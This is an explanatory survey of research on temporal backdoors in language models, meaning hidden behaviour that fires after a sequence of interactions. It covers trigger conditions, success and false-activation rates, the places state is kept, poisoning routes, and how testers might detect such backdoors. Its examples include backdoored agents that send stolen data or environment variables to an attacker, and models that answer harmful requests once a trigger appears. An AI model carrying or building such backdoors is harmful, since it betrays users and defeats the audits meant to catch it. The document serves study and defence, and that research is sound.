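# Temporal backdoors in language models: hidden behaviour that activates only after a sequence of interactions

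## Backdoors, and what a language model carries from one exchange to the next

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only under a chosen condition. A temporal backdoor activates only after several interactions, sometimes days apart. *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) illustrates the idea with a coding assistant. A programmer asks the assistant for some code and gets a good answer. In a new session the programmer asks it to adapt that code, then later to add a feature, and later to refactor it, and each answer is fine. The programmer then makes another ordinary request of the same kind, and the assistant returns something malicious.

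The last request doesn't look suspicious, and a tester who tried it on a fresh file would get a normal answer. The programmer's result was different because, with each reply, the assistant had hidden a small record in the file of which of the attacker's conditions had already occurred. The programmer returned that record each time by pasting the file back in.

### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A chat assistant works the same way. A conversation is still one long sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a guide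 from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models.

The chat template is the markup that turns a conversation into that sequence. It wraps each message in markers that show whether it comes from the user, the assistant (the model) or the system. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B, one of which puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the other puts a role label in front of every message. Many templates also add a marker at the end that opens the assistant's reply. If a developer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

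One user message and the model's reply to it make a turn. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces one reply, and it grows as the conversation goes on. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, write the user's messages as u and the assistant's answers as a, so that the context for the third reply is

D₃ = ((u₁, a₁), (u₂, a₂), u₃).

The model's input contains no turn number, but the template's markers accumulate in a regular pattern, so the input does hold information about how far the conversation has gone. The input's length is limited, and Anthropic's guide *Context windows* gives the limit as a million tokens for several of its Claude models.

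A session is a conversation, or a task for an agent, that starts with a fresh context. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. Software carries out some of the model's outputs as commands, such as opening a file or sending an email, and puts the results into the model's next input. The context of one session does not carry over to the next unless something puts it back.

Most applications also put a system prompt before the user's first message. It contains the developer's standing instructions, such as an instruction to act as a concise financial assistant. The user normally doesn't see it.

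Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, after the long first phase (pretraining) on a huge body of text. It is how a base model becomes a chat assistant. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists as a misconception the idea that it only adds a thin layer on top of an untouched core. A backdoor introduced through fine-tuning is therefore stored in those same weights, and the owner has no separate component to find and delete.

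### Trigger, payload and two rates

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is the behaviour that follows. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a very small example. A model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, so a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito is still told it is Lima. The backdoored version does the same except when a question opens with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:". The payload is to agree with the user's wrong answer.

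Khilar planted this backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to a model's training data. A fraction of the examples paired the phrase with agreement, and the model learned the link during training. The technique is older than chat assistants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Its designers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the attacker had picked.

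Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of cases meeting the trigger condition in which the payload appears. The false activation rate is the share of cases not meeting the condition in which the payload appears anyway. Suppose a tester runs 200 histories through a backdoored assistant. Half of them meet the attacker's condition and half do not, and the payload turns up in 94 of the first hundred and 3 of the second. Then

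attack success rate = 94 / 100 = 94%

false activation rate = 3 / 100 = 3%.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, use this same layout, with 100 triggered and 100 untriggered runs on matching tasks.

A false activation rate of 3% is a problem for the attacker if the trigger is rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand meets the trigger condition. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 meet it, and about 94 of those produce the payload. About 2,997 of the remaining 99,900 produce it too. Some 97% of the payload's appearances would then come without the trigger, and someone would very likely notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to care about the false activation rate at least as much as about how reliably the trigger works.

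Researchers use different names for these rates. Lu and colleagues give a "clean rate", which is 100% minus the false activation rate. "Clean accuracy" means different things in the next two papers. Khilar uses it for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88, and the other 12% are mostly due to a small model's limited knowledge of capital cities. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of untriggered outputs that don't contain the payload, so a figure of 0.88 there would mean a false activation rate of 12%.

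The studies also differ in the unit they count. Lu and colleagues count single turns, while Dai and colleagues count whole runs of several sessions, in which one early mistake can spoil the result. A 90% success rate is therefore harder to reach when counting whole runs.

The choice of untriggered test cases also matters, because a backdoor that ignores ordinary text may still fire on text that resembles its trigger. Souly and colleagues therefore include near-miss triggers, which look similar to the real one, in their tests and report how often the model behaves normally on them.

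### Why a stateless model can still have a history

When engineers call a language model stateless, they mean that ordinary use does not change its weights. Lin points out that the word means no more than that. It does not imply that each reply is independent of earlier exchanges.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which other programs send requests to Claude. The interface is stateless by default, so a program has to send the whole conversation with every request. Developers can also write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation so that the program sends only what is new. The stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. Storing it this way does not change the model's weights.

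The usual formula for a backdoor helps to see what follows. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) has the model's normal response as

y = f(x | θ),

where x is the user's input and θ the weights. An attack replaces x with x\*, an input that contains the trigger, and the response becomes y\* = f(x\* | θ). The weights are the same in both lines. So if a model is to behave differently because of something that happened last Tuesday, either a trace of last Tuesday has to be somewhere in its input, or something other than f has to be keeping count. (Replies also vary by chance, because the software often picks tokens partly at random, but chance keeps no record.)

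A temporal backdoor's state is the record of which parts of the trigger condition the history has met so far. This state must survive from one interaction to the next, and the place that stores it in between is called its carrier. There are four carriers.

1. **The running conversation.** The application sends all the earlier turns along with each new message, so the history is simply there in the context.
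2. **The model's own reingested outputs.** A user brings an earlier reply, such as a code file or an email, into a new session, and any state that the model encoded in it (its "implicit memory", in Salem and colleagues' term) comes back too.
3. **An agent's memory store.** The agent saves notes in one session and the software loads them into the context of the next, which is the arrangement that Dai and colleagues exploit.
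4. **Program code around the weights.** A small module shipped with the model counts how often the trigger has occurred and alters the output once the count is high enough, as in the prototype that Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, built.

The first three carriers put the history into x, while the fourth leaves x unchanged and wraps f in a program with its own memory.

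Lin divides the places where deployed systems keep information into three layers: the weights, the current context, and external stores such as logs, user profiles and document indexes. The conversation and the agent's memory store fit easily into these layers, but reingested outputs fit less well. A source file in a company's repository can carry state from one session to another even though nobody designed it as part of the assistant's memory, so a security team that checked every memory feature of the product could miss it.

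### Who could plant one

The most direct way to spread a backdoor is to publish a model that contains it. Anyone can take an open-weight model (one with freely downloadable weights), fine-tune a backdoor into it, upload it to a public platform and wait for others to build on it. Salem and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both consider this attacker, who has full control of the fine-tuning but almost no control afterwards. Dai and colleagues do let the attacker expose the running agent to an initial trigger once.

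An attacker can also interfere between the maker and the user. Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who tampers with a finished model and attaches the counting module while a supplier packages or distributes it. This attacker needs no access to the training data, but the attack works only if the victim runs the altered package unmodified, including the added logic.

Attackers can also plant backdoors through the training data. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, which outsiders can edit, and fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor the models, but 250 were enough for every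 size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The result is a general warning about the supply of training data, and it bears only indirectly on temporal backdoors. Those pretraining runs used about the simplest kind of backdoor, in which a fixed trigger string makes the model output gibberish. A backdoor that depends on several conditions gives the model more to learn, so it may need more examples.

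Someone who supplies the training code can plant a backdoor without poisoning any files. Lu and colleagues describe a malicious insider, a contractor or a compromised software provider who alters the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The altered code swaps in the attacker's target responses during training. The stored data stays clean, so an inspector could read every example and find nothing wrong. According to NIST, attacks by people who control the training source code are still hard to mitigate.

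NIST also cautions that poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The real cases it describes are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Unlike a model with fixed weights, all three kept learning from what users sent them after release.

The remaining attacker needs no access to training. Many companies build their product on another firm's model and write only the system prompt, and Salem and colleagues include whoever writes that prompt among those who could plant a temporal backdoor. The hidden instructions are then in one application's prompt. The model's weights are unchanged and it behaves normally everywhere else, so an audit of the model alone would find nothing.

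## How a condition on history differs from a single trigger

An ordinary backdoor depends only on the current input, not on earlier interactions. Let g(x) = 1 if the input x contains the attacker's trigger and g(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The payload appears when g(x) = 1. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that this is still the usual design in research on language models, though some studies spread the condition over a conversation.

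A temporal backdoor needs an update rule as well as a test. After each interaction the rule computes a new state,

s′ = δ(s, x),

from the old state s and the new input x. (The letter is δ because f already stands for the model.) The payload appears when s′ satisfies the attacker's condition.

Dai and colleagues add a third function, λ(s, x), which gives the agent's action at each step, because an agent may do part of the damage early, for instance by copying private information into its notes. A system with these parts is a Mealy machine, which George Mealy described in a 1955 paper on circuit design.

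One of their backdoored agents collects bad news about a company: negative earnings, negative cash flow and halted supplies. Its state is three bits, one for each item in that order. Suppose the agent reads about cash flow on Monday and again on Tuesday, about earnings on Wednesday and about supplies on Friday. The state goes

000 → 010 → 010 → 110 → 111,

and on Friday the agent sends a report to an address that the attacker chose.

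### Four kinds of condition

The studies so far use four basic kinds of condition, which an attacker can also combine:

- A count: the payload appears once 500 messages have contained the trigger phrase.
- A set of events in any order: it appears once the user has mentioned a merger, a layoff and a lawsuit.
- An ordered sequence: it appears once an agent has opened a calendar, then an invoice, then a contract.
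- A position in the conversation: it appears from the ninth turn onward.

Conditions on history differ in how much state they require. A count up to 500 takes 501 possible values, or nine bits. A set of three events takes eight values, because any combination of them may have occurred so far. An ordered sequence of three takes four, because only the number of completed steps matters. For a condition on position, the state is the turn number, which the conversation itself supplies. Lu and colleagues, who built the ninth-turn backdoor, also made a version that needs both a late turn and a keyword in the current message.

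Some conditions combine features of a count and a set. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), a controller counts distinct triggers from a fixed list. Each trigger raises the count by one the first time the user includes it, and repeats leave the count unchanged. The paper describes the controller as keeping only the count, but it must also have some record of which triggers have occurred to recognise a repeat.

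A state can also move backwards. In another of Dai and colleagues' programs, the agent saves a record with a version number and checks the version in a later session. If the record is out of date, the agent discards it and returns to the collecting stage. Whether a condition can reset or only accumulates matters a great deal for testing.

A model may learn a different condition from the one the attacker intended. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse a harmless request only after two different triggers appeared in two separate user messages. That is a set condition, so order should not matter and repeating one trigger should do nothing. One version of their Mistral-7B model, with people's names as triggers, came close to this. It refused in 97.6% of cases with the names in the training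 order, in 98.4% with the names swapped, and in 0.2% when the first name appeared twice. Another version, trained with rare nonsense tokens as triggers and more poisoned data, refused in 73.8% of cases when the first token appeared twice. It had learned something closer to a count of odd tokens. A tester would find that backdoor more easily, because more inputs set it off.

A single trigger with a lasting effect is simpler than a condition on history, because the trigger only has to occur once. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) models a trigger that enters an agent's plan, memory or tool results at one step, after which the software copies it into later steps.

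### Calendar and news triggers

Some researchers use "temporal backdoor" to mean a backdoor triggered by a date. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to run terminal commands for programmers. If the system prompt gives a date in 2026, the model does what the user asked and also uploads the computer's environment variables, which can include passwords and access keys, to the attacker. If the date is between 2015 and 2025, the model does only what the user asked. The finished model's attack success rate averaged 99.6%, and its false activation rate averaged 0.7%.

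A single input satisfies this condition. A tester could have found the backdoor with twelve trials, one for each year from 2015 to 2026, and anyone who tested the model in 2026 with the correct date in the prompt would have triggered it by accident. The same is true of the trigger in the Sleeper Agents experiments, a prompt that gives the year as 2024.

*ContextBench* (2025) includes a "Temporal Backdoor Task" in which the trigger is a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023. A single such headline is enough to activate the backdoor, as in other experiments that use future events as triggers. The task is to recover the trigger, and GPT-4o scores each attempt from 0 to 10 by how closely it resembles such a headline.

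A calendar or news trigger depends on when the conversation takes place, and a date or headline in the current input supplies that information. The simple test g(x) describes such a trigger completely, and no state has to survive from one interaction to the next. For a tester, this makes year triggers quite different from delayed and stateful backdoors, although Imu and colleagues put all three in one category.

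### What testing costs

Suppose a tester has a list of 1,000 candidate messages and knows that the trigger consists of messages on the list. For a single trigger, 1,000 trials settle the matter. For an unordered set of three different messages, the number of possibilities is

(1,000 × 999 × 998) / 6 = 166,167,000.

There are 1,000³, or a billion, possible ordered sequences of three, with repeats allowed. The table assumes that the tester starts over for each trial and can run ten trials a second.

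| Trigger | Trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| Three messages in any order | 166,167,000 | About 192 days |
| Three messages in a fixed order | 1,000,000,000 | About 3.2 years |

The gap is wider than the table shows if each message takes its own turn, because each trial in the last two rows then needs three turns. Tong and colleagues describe the growth of the search space as polynomial, which is right if the number of triggers stays fixed. Doubling the candidate list to 2,000 doubles the work for a single trigger and multiplies it by about eight for a set of three. Adding triggers increases the work much more, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of eight from the original list.

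Combining events also lets the attacker make the trigger very rare without using any strange words. If each of three everyday events occurs in 1% of histories, and they are independent, all three occur together in one history in a million.

The large numbers in the table apply only if the tester starts a new history for each trial. If the condition is a set that only accumulates, the tester can instead send all 1,000 messages in the same history. That history then contains every possible set of three, so 1,000 messages cover the same sets as 166 million separate trials. An ordered sequence takes three passes through the list, or 3,000 messages, provided that the irrelevant messages in between don't interfere.

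An attacker can rule out this shortcut by making the condition reset. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes an agent whose backdoor advances only when specific triggers appear in its surroundings in a set order. If something disrupts the sequence, the agent takes a "rollback" action and returns to ordinary behaviour. A tester running through a long list would keep breaking the sequence, and would again need something like a billion trials.

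The other two conditions take fewer messages to test. With 1,000 candidates and a threshold of 500, testing a count condition takes at most 500,000 messages. Testing a position condition such as Lu and colleagues' takes nine messages of any content.

### Why the final context is enough

Salem and colleagues argue from the structure of temporal backdoors that detecting one requires a tester to reproduce a whole history of interactions, and that a tester probably cannot reach the accumulated state before the model's release. If they were right, testing before release would be nearly useless against these attacks.

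The conclusion is too strong for a stateless model. If two histories produce exactly the same context, the model assigns the same probability to each possible reply, even if one of the histories never happened. A tester who can write the triggering state into the context therefore doesn't need to run the interactions that would normally produce it.

Researchers have tested these backdoors by writing the state in directly, without the earlier interactions that would normally produce it. Salem and colleagues paired each of 6,000 user queries with five random states and wrote those states into the inputs, which gave them 30,000 inputs that simulated earlier interactions. Dai and colleagues tested each step of their main attack on its own, in sessions that began with the required state and data already in place. The last step, which sends the stolen information out, succeeded in 98% to 100% of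 those sessions, depending on the model. Complete runs, in which the agent had to build up the state itself over five sessions, succeeded in 71.7% to 94.7% of cases on average. Writing the state in was easier than building it up because fewer things could go wrong.

A set condition that only accumulates has an even simpler weakness, which is that a single long message may be enough to meet it. Salem and colleagues' time bomb tracks eight signs of financial distress, and its new state includes every sign in either the old state or the current message. One message that mentions all eight should therefore take the state from empty to full, as long as the model recognises them all. In their published example of the payload, the model replies to a café owner who writes that everything is going wrong all at once.

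This trick doesn't work on every design. Ding and colleagues' module counts a message only if it contains exactly the required number of trigger words. Their experiments required two out of four, so a message with all four would not count. An ordered chain may also require its steps to arrive separately.

The tester also has to be able to write to the part of the context where the trigger appears. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in the model's earlier reply. A harmless question leads the model to use the word, and the backdoor becomes active in a later turn. The training data is designed to weaken the link between the question and the word, so that activation depends on the reply alone. A tester who put the word only into user messages could miss the backdoor. An interface that lets developers write the earlier assistant messages, as Anthropic's does, would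 let the tester put the word there, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. For an agent, the tester would also need to be able to edit memory files and tool results.

Older kinds of AI agent show what would happen if the model had its own memory. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) describes an agent that moves around a grid with holes in it and sees only the squares next to it, so it has to remember what it saw earlier. The trigger appears at step 12 and then vanishes from the agent's observations, but the agent still heads north-west instead of north-east. A tester who controlled only the current observation therefore could not reproduce the behaviour.

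The exception is a counter in code outside the model, such as Ding and colleagues' module, because no message can set its count to 499. They argue that brute-force probing would fail before the threshold. If each probe has a small independent chance p of exposing the backdoor, the chance that all n probes fail is at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, 500 probes would all fail about 61% of the time.

But the probes are not independent when the backdoor counts them, because each probe that contains the right trigger moves the counter closer to its threshold. One of their examples is a financial chatbot that recommends a fraudulent stock after 10,000 occurrences of a common question. A tester who repeated that question ten times a second would reach the threshold in about 17 minutes, but the tester doesn't know which question to repeat, or how often. The count also returns to zero by default when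 the model reloads, so a tester who loads a fresh copy for every trial will never see the payload. Reading the program code is more direct, since the counter has to be somewhere in the package.

Imu and colleagues' attack is a mixed case. Their controller keeps the count outside the model but passes the result to the model as a hidden token in the input. A user can't type that token into the application, but someone with direct access to the model could add it to the input and trigger the final stage of the attack without any history.

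### What a secret encoding adds

Researchers who designed the encoding can easily write the right state into the context. In Salem and colleagues' attack, the main obstacle for a tester who has only the model is not knowing what that state looks like.

How hard the backdoor is to find by testing depends on how it records which conditions have occurred. Suppose the attacker uses one invisible character for each condition that has occurred and a different one for each that has not. Once every condition has occurred, the record is just the first character repeated. With 20 candidate characters and up to 32 repetitions, a tester who suspected this scheme would need at most 640 trials. If the record is in the writing itself, for example in how many examples a reply gives, the tester has no comparable list of possibilities to try.

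Even then, the tester can let the model write the state by sending a message, pasting the reply into a new session with the next message, and repeating, without understanding the encoding. The effort required again depends on whether the condition accumulates or resets. Salem and colleagues point out that state in reingested outputs is reliably "append only". A user may bring back an old file, and the model can't tell whether it deleted a missing mark or never added it. Conditions that reset are therefore hard to build this way, and a tester can work through a long list to satisfy those that only accumulate. The model may make copying mistakes, so several short chains with many topics in each message would probably work better than one long chain.

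Dai and colleagues' agents use a more familiar kind of secret, a random five-character string that starts the attack and that the agent then keeps in its memory along with the state. Even if the string contained only lower-case letters, there would be about 11.9 million possibilities. The same string would be just as hard to guess if an attacker used it as the trigger of an ordinary backdoor.

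## Triggers spread over the turns or steps of one session

The running conversation is the simplest of the four carriers, because the application already keeps earlier turns in the model's context and the attacker doesn't have to train the model to store anything. The model only has to detect when all parts of the trigger are in its context, and behave normally when any part is missing.

The second of these is harder to teach. If every training conversation that contains trigger A also contains trigger B and ends in the payload, the model could just as well learn that A alone is enough. Researchers therefore add partial examples, conversations where only part of the condition holds and the model answers normally. All four designs below use some form of these examples, and all four lose their state when the session ends or when the application drops old turns to save space.

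### Topics and words in separate messages

*Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Yunzhuo Hao, Wenkai Yang and Yankai Lin, 2024) describes an early backdoor of this kind, in which the triggers are topics. In one version, the user asks harmful questions about robbery and drugs in separate turns, in either order. The backdoored model refuses the first question, as it should, but answers the second. In the other version, the first topic is banking, which is harmless. The model explains how to deposit cash at a machine, and later explains how to steal from a cashier when the user asks.

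Hao and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, TinyLlama-Chat with 1.1 billion parameters and Vicuna with 7 billion. About 2,000 of the roughly 24,000 training conversations (8%) contained both topics and ended in a harmful answer. The rest were conversations with only one of the topics, refusals of other harmful questions, and ordinary helpful conversations. They tested each version on 100 new conversations containing both topics. They counted the attack as successful only if the model responded safely to the first question and then gave a harmful answer to the second.

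| Model | Topics | Without poisoned data | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Robbery and drugs | 18% | 76% |
| TinyLlama | Banking, then robbery | 8% | 86% |
| Vicuna | Robbery and drugs | 12% | 94% |
| Vicuna | Banking, then robbery | 3% | 93% |

The third column provides a useful check that many backdoor studies omit. Small chat models sometimes answer harmful questions anyway, so the backdoor accounts for only about 58 of TinyLlama's 76 percentage points in the first row. When a conversation contained just one of the harmful topics, the backdoored Vicuna refused 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the version without poisoned data, so testing robbery and drugs in separate conversations would not have revealed the backdoor.

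The combination also works when both topics appear in a single message. Hao and colleagues trained two models on such messages, and these reached 80% and 81%. But the messages were strange, such as one that combined a question about whether both holders of a joint account can have debit cards with a question about how to steal a vehicle. When the topics are spread over several turns, each message can look like something a person would write. Splitting the condition also helped the backdoor survive later safety training, while the same training removed most of a comparison backdoor triggered by robbery alone.

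Tong and colleagues, also in 2024, used words instead of topics as triggers, with two triggers together making the model refuse a harmless request. They compare this design to secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret among several people so that nobody can recover it without enough of the pieces. They tried nonsense tokens, people's names and strings found by an automated search, and they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with 5%, 10% or 20% of the conversations poisoned. Those percentages exclude the partial examples, which had one trigger and a normal answer.

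The best-known result is for Mistral-7B, with two nonsense tokens as the trigger. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 99%. The false activation rate was at most 3% when only one token appeared and zero when neither did.

The backdoor worked much less well in Llama-3-8B with the same tokens and the same 5% poisoning rate. Its success rate was 75%, and the model also refused in about 38% of conversations with one token and 36% of those with none, often enough that regular users would notice a problem. With 20% poisoned, the success rate rose to 99.7% and refusals without any trigger token fell to about 4%, though one of the tokens alone still caused a refusal in 17% of cases.

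Tong and colleagues suggest that the smaller model learns such shortcuts more easily. Hao and colleagues instead conclude from their results that larger models memorise a backdoor better. Neither comparison is good evidence about size, because each pairs models from different families, and 7 billion parameters is hardly different from 8 billion.

There is also reason to doubt the claim that the position of the triggers doesn't matter. In training, the triggers were always in the first two user messages. For the test, Tong and colleagues swapped the two triggers, or kept their order and moved the second one to the third message. These are the results for Mistral-7B with 5% poisoning:

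| Triggers | As in training | Swapped | One message further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense tokens | 99% | 70% | 68% |
| Names | 98% | 98% | 54% |
| Searched strings | 94% | 94% | 76% |

The order of the triggers mattered only for the nonsense tokens, but putting more messages between the triggers reduced success for all three trigger types. In the worst case, which used searched strings and 10% poisoning, one extra message between the triggers cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 12%. Real users won't reliably mention both triggers in consecutive messages, so the 99% figure overstates how well this backdoor would work in practice. Training with the triggers at varying distances might fix this sensitivity to distance.

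Both studies used only two triggers, and their models are small and old by today's standards. The studies matter mainly because they introduced the idea. Later work on agents used longer trigger conditions.

### A chain of triggers in an agent's task

*BackdoorAgent* describes how an agent's tool results return to its context, so a web page that the agent opens can supply part of a trigger.

Jiyang Qiu, Xinbei Ma and colleagues used this in *Chain-of-Trigger*, which appeared in October 2025. Their agents work in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to search for the product a user wants, open its page and buy it. The backdoored agent buys the most expensive item in the shop instead. The attack has three steps:

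1. The user's instruction contains the first trigger, a rare token. The agent ignores the request and takes the attacker's first action.
2. The page that comes back contains the second trigger. The agent has now seen both in order, and it takes the second action.
3. The next page contains the third trigger, and the agent takes the third action.

The attacker explores the shop beforehand to learn which page each action leads to, and picks text from those pages as the later triggers.

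The agent returns to normal behaviour if a page lacks the expected trigger or a later trigger appears without the earlier ones. It learns this from training examples in which the chain is broken or the triggers are out of order. Judging by the mixing proportions in the paper, about 20% of the training examples for the text models contained an intact chain and 9% a broken or disordered one.

Qiu and colleagues tested four text models on 393 runs. AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B, which had already been trained in this shop, took the attacker's action every time at each of the three steps. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 99%, 98% and 95% of cases, and Qwen3-8B in 100%, 95% and 100%. When part of the chain was missing, the false activation rate was never above 4%.

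These are rates for single steps. If failures at different steps are independent, Llama would complete the whole chain in

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 92%

of runs. The rollback was less reliable on this model as well. When the second trigger was missing but the first and third were there, Llama rolled back only 57% of the time. It did not take the attacker's action in the other cases either, so it must have done something else. The study also includes a model that works from images of the shop, for which one table gives the third step's success rate as 100% and another gives it as 75%.

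This condition is easier to meet than one with three independent triggers. The first malicious action needs only the first trigger, and that action brings up the page with the second. If the shop hasn't changed since the attacker explored it, one token in the instruction is enough to set off the whole sequence. The later triggers serve as checks that the agent is where the attacker expected it to be. With 1,000 candidate tokens, a tester who has the same shop therefore needs at most 1,000 trials, rather than the billion needed to search for three unrelated messages in order. In a different shop, the tester would see one odd action followed by a rollback, which is easier to overlook.

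Someone also has to get the first trigger into the user's instruction. Qiu and colleagues tried the ordinary word "exactly", with a particular brand as the attacker's target, and AgentLM-7B again followed the whole chain with no false activations. A version with another rare token and a price range as its target was less precise, taking the third action in 20% of cases where the third trigger was missing. If the trigger is an everyday word, users can set off the attack themselves, but this will happen often, and people will notice that they keep receiving the wrong brand.

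This design spreads both the trigger and the payload over several steps. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, from November 2026, describes an attack that spreads only the payload. A single trigger in a counselling conversation leads the model to steer the user towards the attacker's goal over its later replies, as many as 15 of them in the training data.

The most surprising claim about Chain-of-Trigger is that the backdoor makes agents more robust. Qiu and colleagues compared the backdoored models with versions fine-tuned only on clean data. They tested both in the normal shop, in a shop where the first page came back blank, and in a shop where each page had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. The table gives the share of tasks completed, first with clean fine-tuning and then with the backdoor.

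| Model | Normal shop | First page blank | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 56% → 68% | 59% → 61% | 39% → 47% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 78% → 80% | 55% → 78% | 55% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% → 3% | 0% → 0% | 4% → 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 10% | 22% → 10% | 8% → 7% |

The proposed explanation is sensible, because an agent that learns to go back when a page isn't what it expected learns something useful about faulty pages in general. But only the two models with earlier training in the shop benefited, and the other two mostly did worse than with clean fine-tuning.

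Even for the first two, part of the gain has little to do with robustness. In runs where a random page appeared, the backdoored AgentLM completed 1.8% of its tasks and the backdoored AgentEvol 8.8%, while the clean versions completed none. AgentLM's improvement from 39% to 47% therefore came almost entirely from runs without a random page. The best evidence for the claim is AgentEvol's rise in success from 55% to 78% in the test with a blank first page.

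The comparison does not include a model trained to recover from faulty pages but without a backdoor. Such a model might do just as well, which would mean that the benefit comes from the recovery examples rather than the backdoor. Either way, the backdoored AgentLM would still look like the better product to someone choosing an agent by its benchmark scores.

### A trigger in the model's own reply

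*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Yibo Zhang, Tianrong Guan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger appears in the model's own earlier reply rather than in the user's messages. The main experiments use the word "dormant", which appears in only 0.02% to 0.19% of conversation turns in three public datasets but fits naturally into answers about volcanoes, bank accounts or biology. If the model's first reply contains the word, the model complies in the next turn with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

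Each pair of conversations in the training data has the same harmless first question and harmful second request. In one conversation, the first reply contains the trigger word and the second reply complies. In the other, the first reply says much the same thing without the word, and the second reply refuses. Since almost everything else is equal, the word is the only good predictor of whether the second reply complies.

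Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and DeepSeek-R1, each with 1,000 training conversations. A poisoning rate of 5% means 50 conversations with the word and a harmful answer, plus 50 matched refusals.

The published attack success rates, between 84% and 100% at this level, count only the conversations in which the word had already appeared. The attack can also fail earlier, if the first question doesn't draw out the word. To get the share of all attempts that succeed, one has to multiply the two rates. For Llama 2,

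0.60 × 0.94 ≈ 0.56.

| Model | Word appeared | Harmful answer once it had | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60% | 94% | 56% |
| Mistral | 50.5% | 100% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 84% | 31% |
| Gemma | 22% | 100% | 22% |

Gemma looks perfect in the third column and is the worst in the last.

The last column describes a single attempt with a question from the broader set, but a deliberate attacker can do better. The payload mainly serves a user who wants an answer that the model should refuse. That user can choose the first question, read the reply and start again if the word isn't there, which would take four or five attempts on average with Gemma. A well-chosen question makes restarting unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues picked five questions by hand and asked each one 40 times, and the word appeared in all 200 replies from every model. They had deliberately used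 weaker questions in the main test because they also needed enough conversations without the word for comparison. The third column is therefore close to what a deliberate attacker would achieve, although the paper gives no figures for harmful answers after those five questions.

When the word failed to appear, the backdoor should have stayed off, but at 5% poisoning Llama 2 still answered the harmful request in 11% of conversations and Gemma in 17%. After an ordinary first question, the figures were only 2% and 1%. The samples are small, but these two models also seem to respond to something else in the conversation, perhaps the subject or a word of similar meaning, despite the matched pairs. Including these cases raises the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer to about 61% for Llama 2 and 36% for Gemma. Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 show much less of this or none.

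Other words worked as triggers. With "innate", all four models reached 100% at 5% poisoning once the word had appeared. With "recessive", the rates ranged from 73% for Gemma to 100% for Mistral. Filters that look for suspicious user messages did little against the attack, because the trigger isn't in any user message.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for an explanation in Llama 2's activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes from its input as it produces a reply. Earlier research had found that the further a request's activations lie along a certain direction, the more likely a chat model is to refuse. Researchers can estimate this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

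The experiment compared 100 pairs of conversations. Each pair had identical harmful requests, but the earlier reply differed by one word, such as "serene" in place of "dormant". With the trigger word, the refusal signal in the last layer was weaker in 95 of the 100 pairs, and its average strength fell from 71.04 to 67.89.

The effect is very consistent, but the drop is only about 4%, and the experiment doesn't establish that it causes the model to comply. A stronger test would be to restore the signal to its usual level and see whether the refusals return. The paper also reports no figures for the same pairs on an unpoisoned Llama 2, where changing a word might also shift the signal slightly.

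Zhang and colleagues list stateless interfaces among the settings where the attack cannot work. That is true only if the application leaves earlier turns out of each request, and chat applications normally include them.
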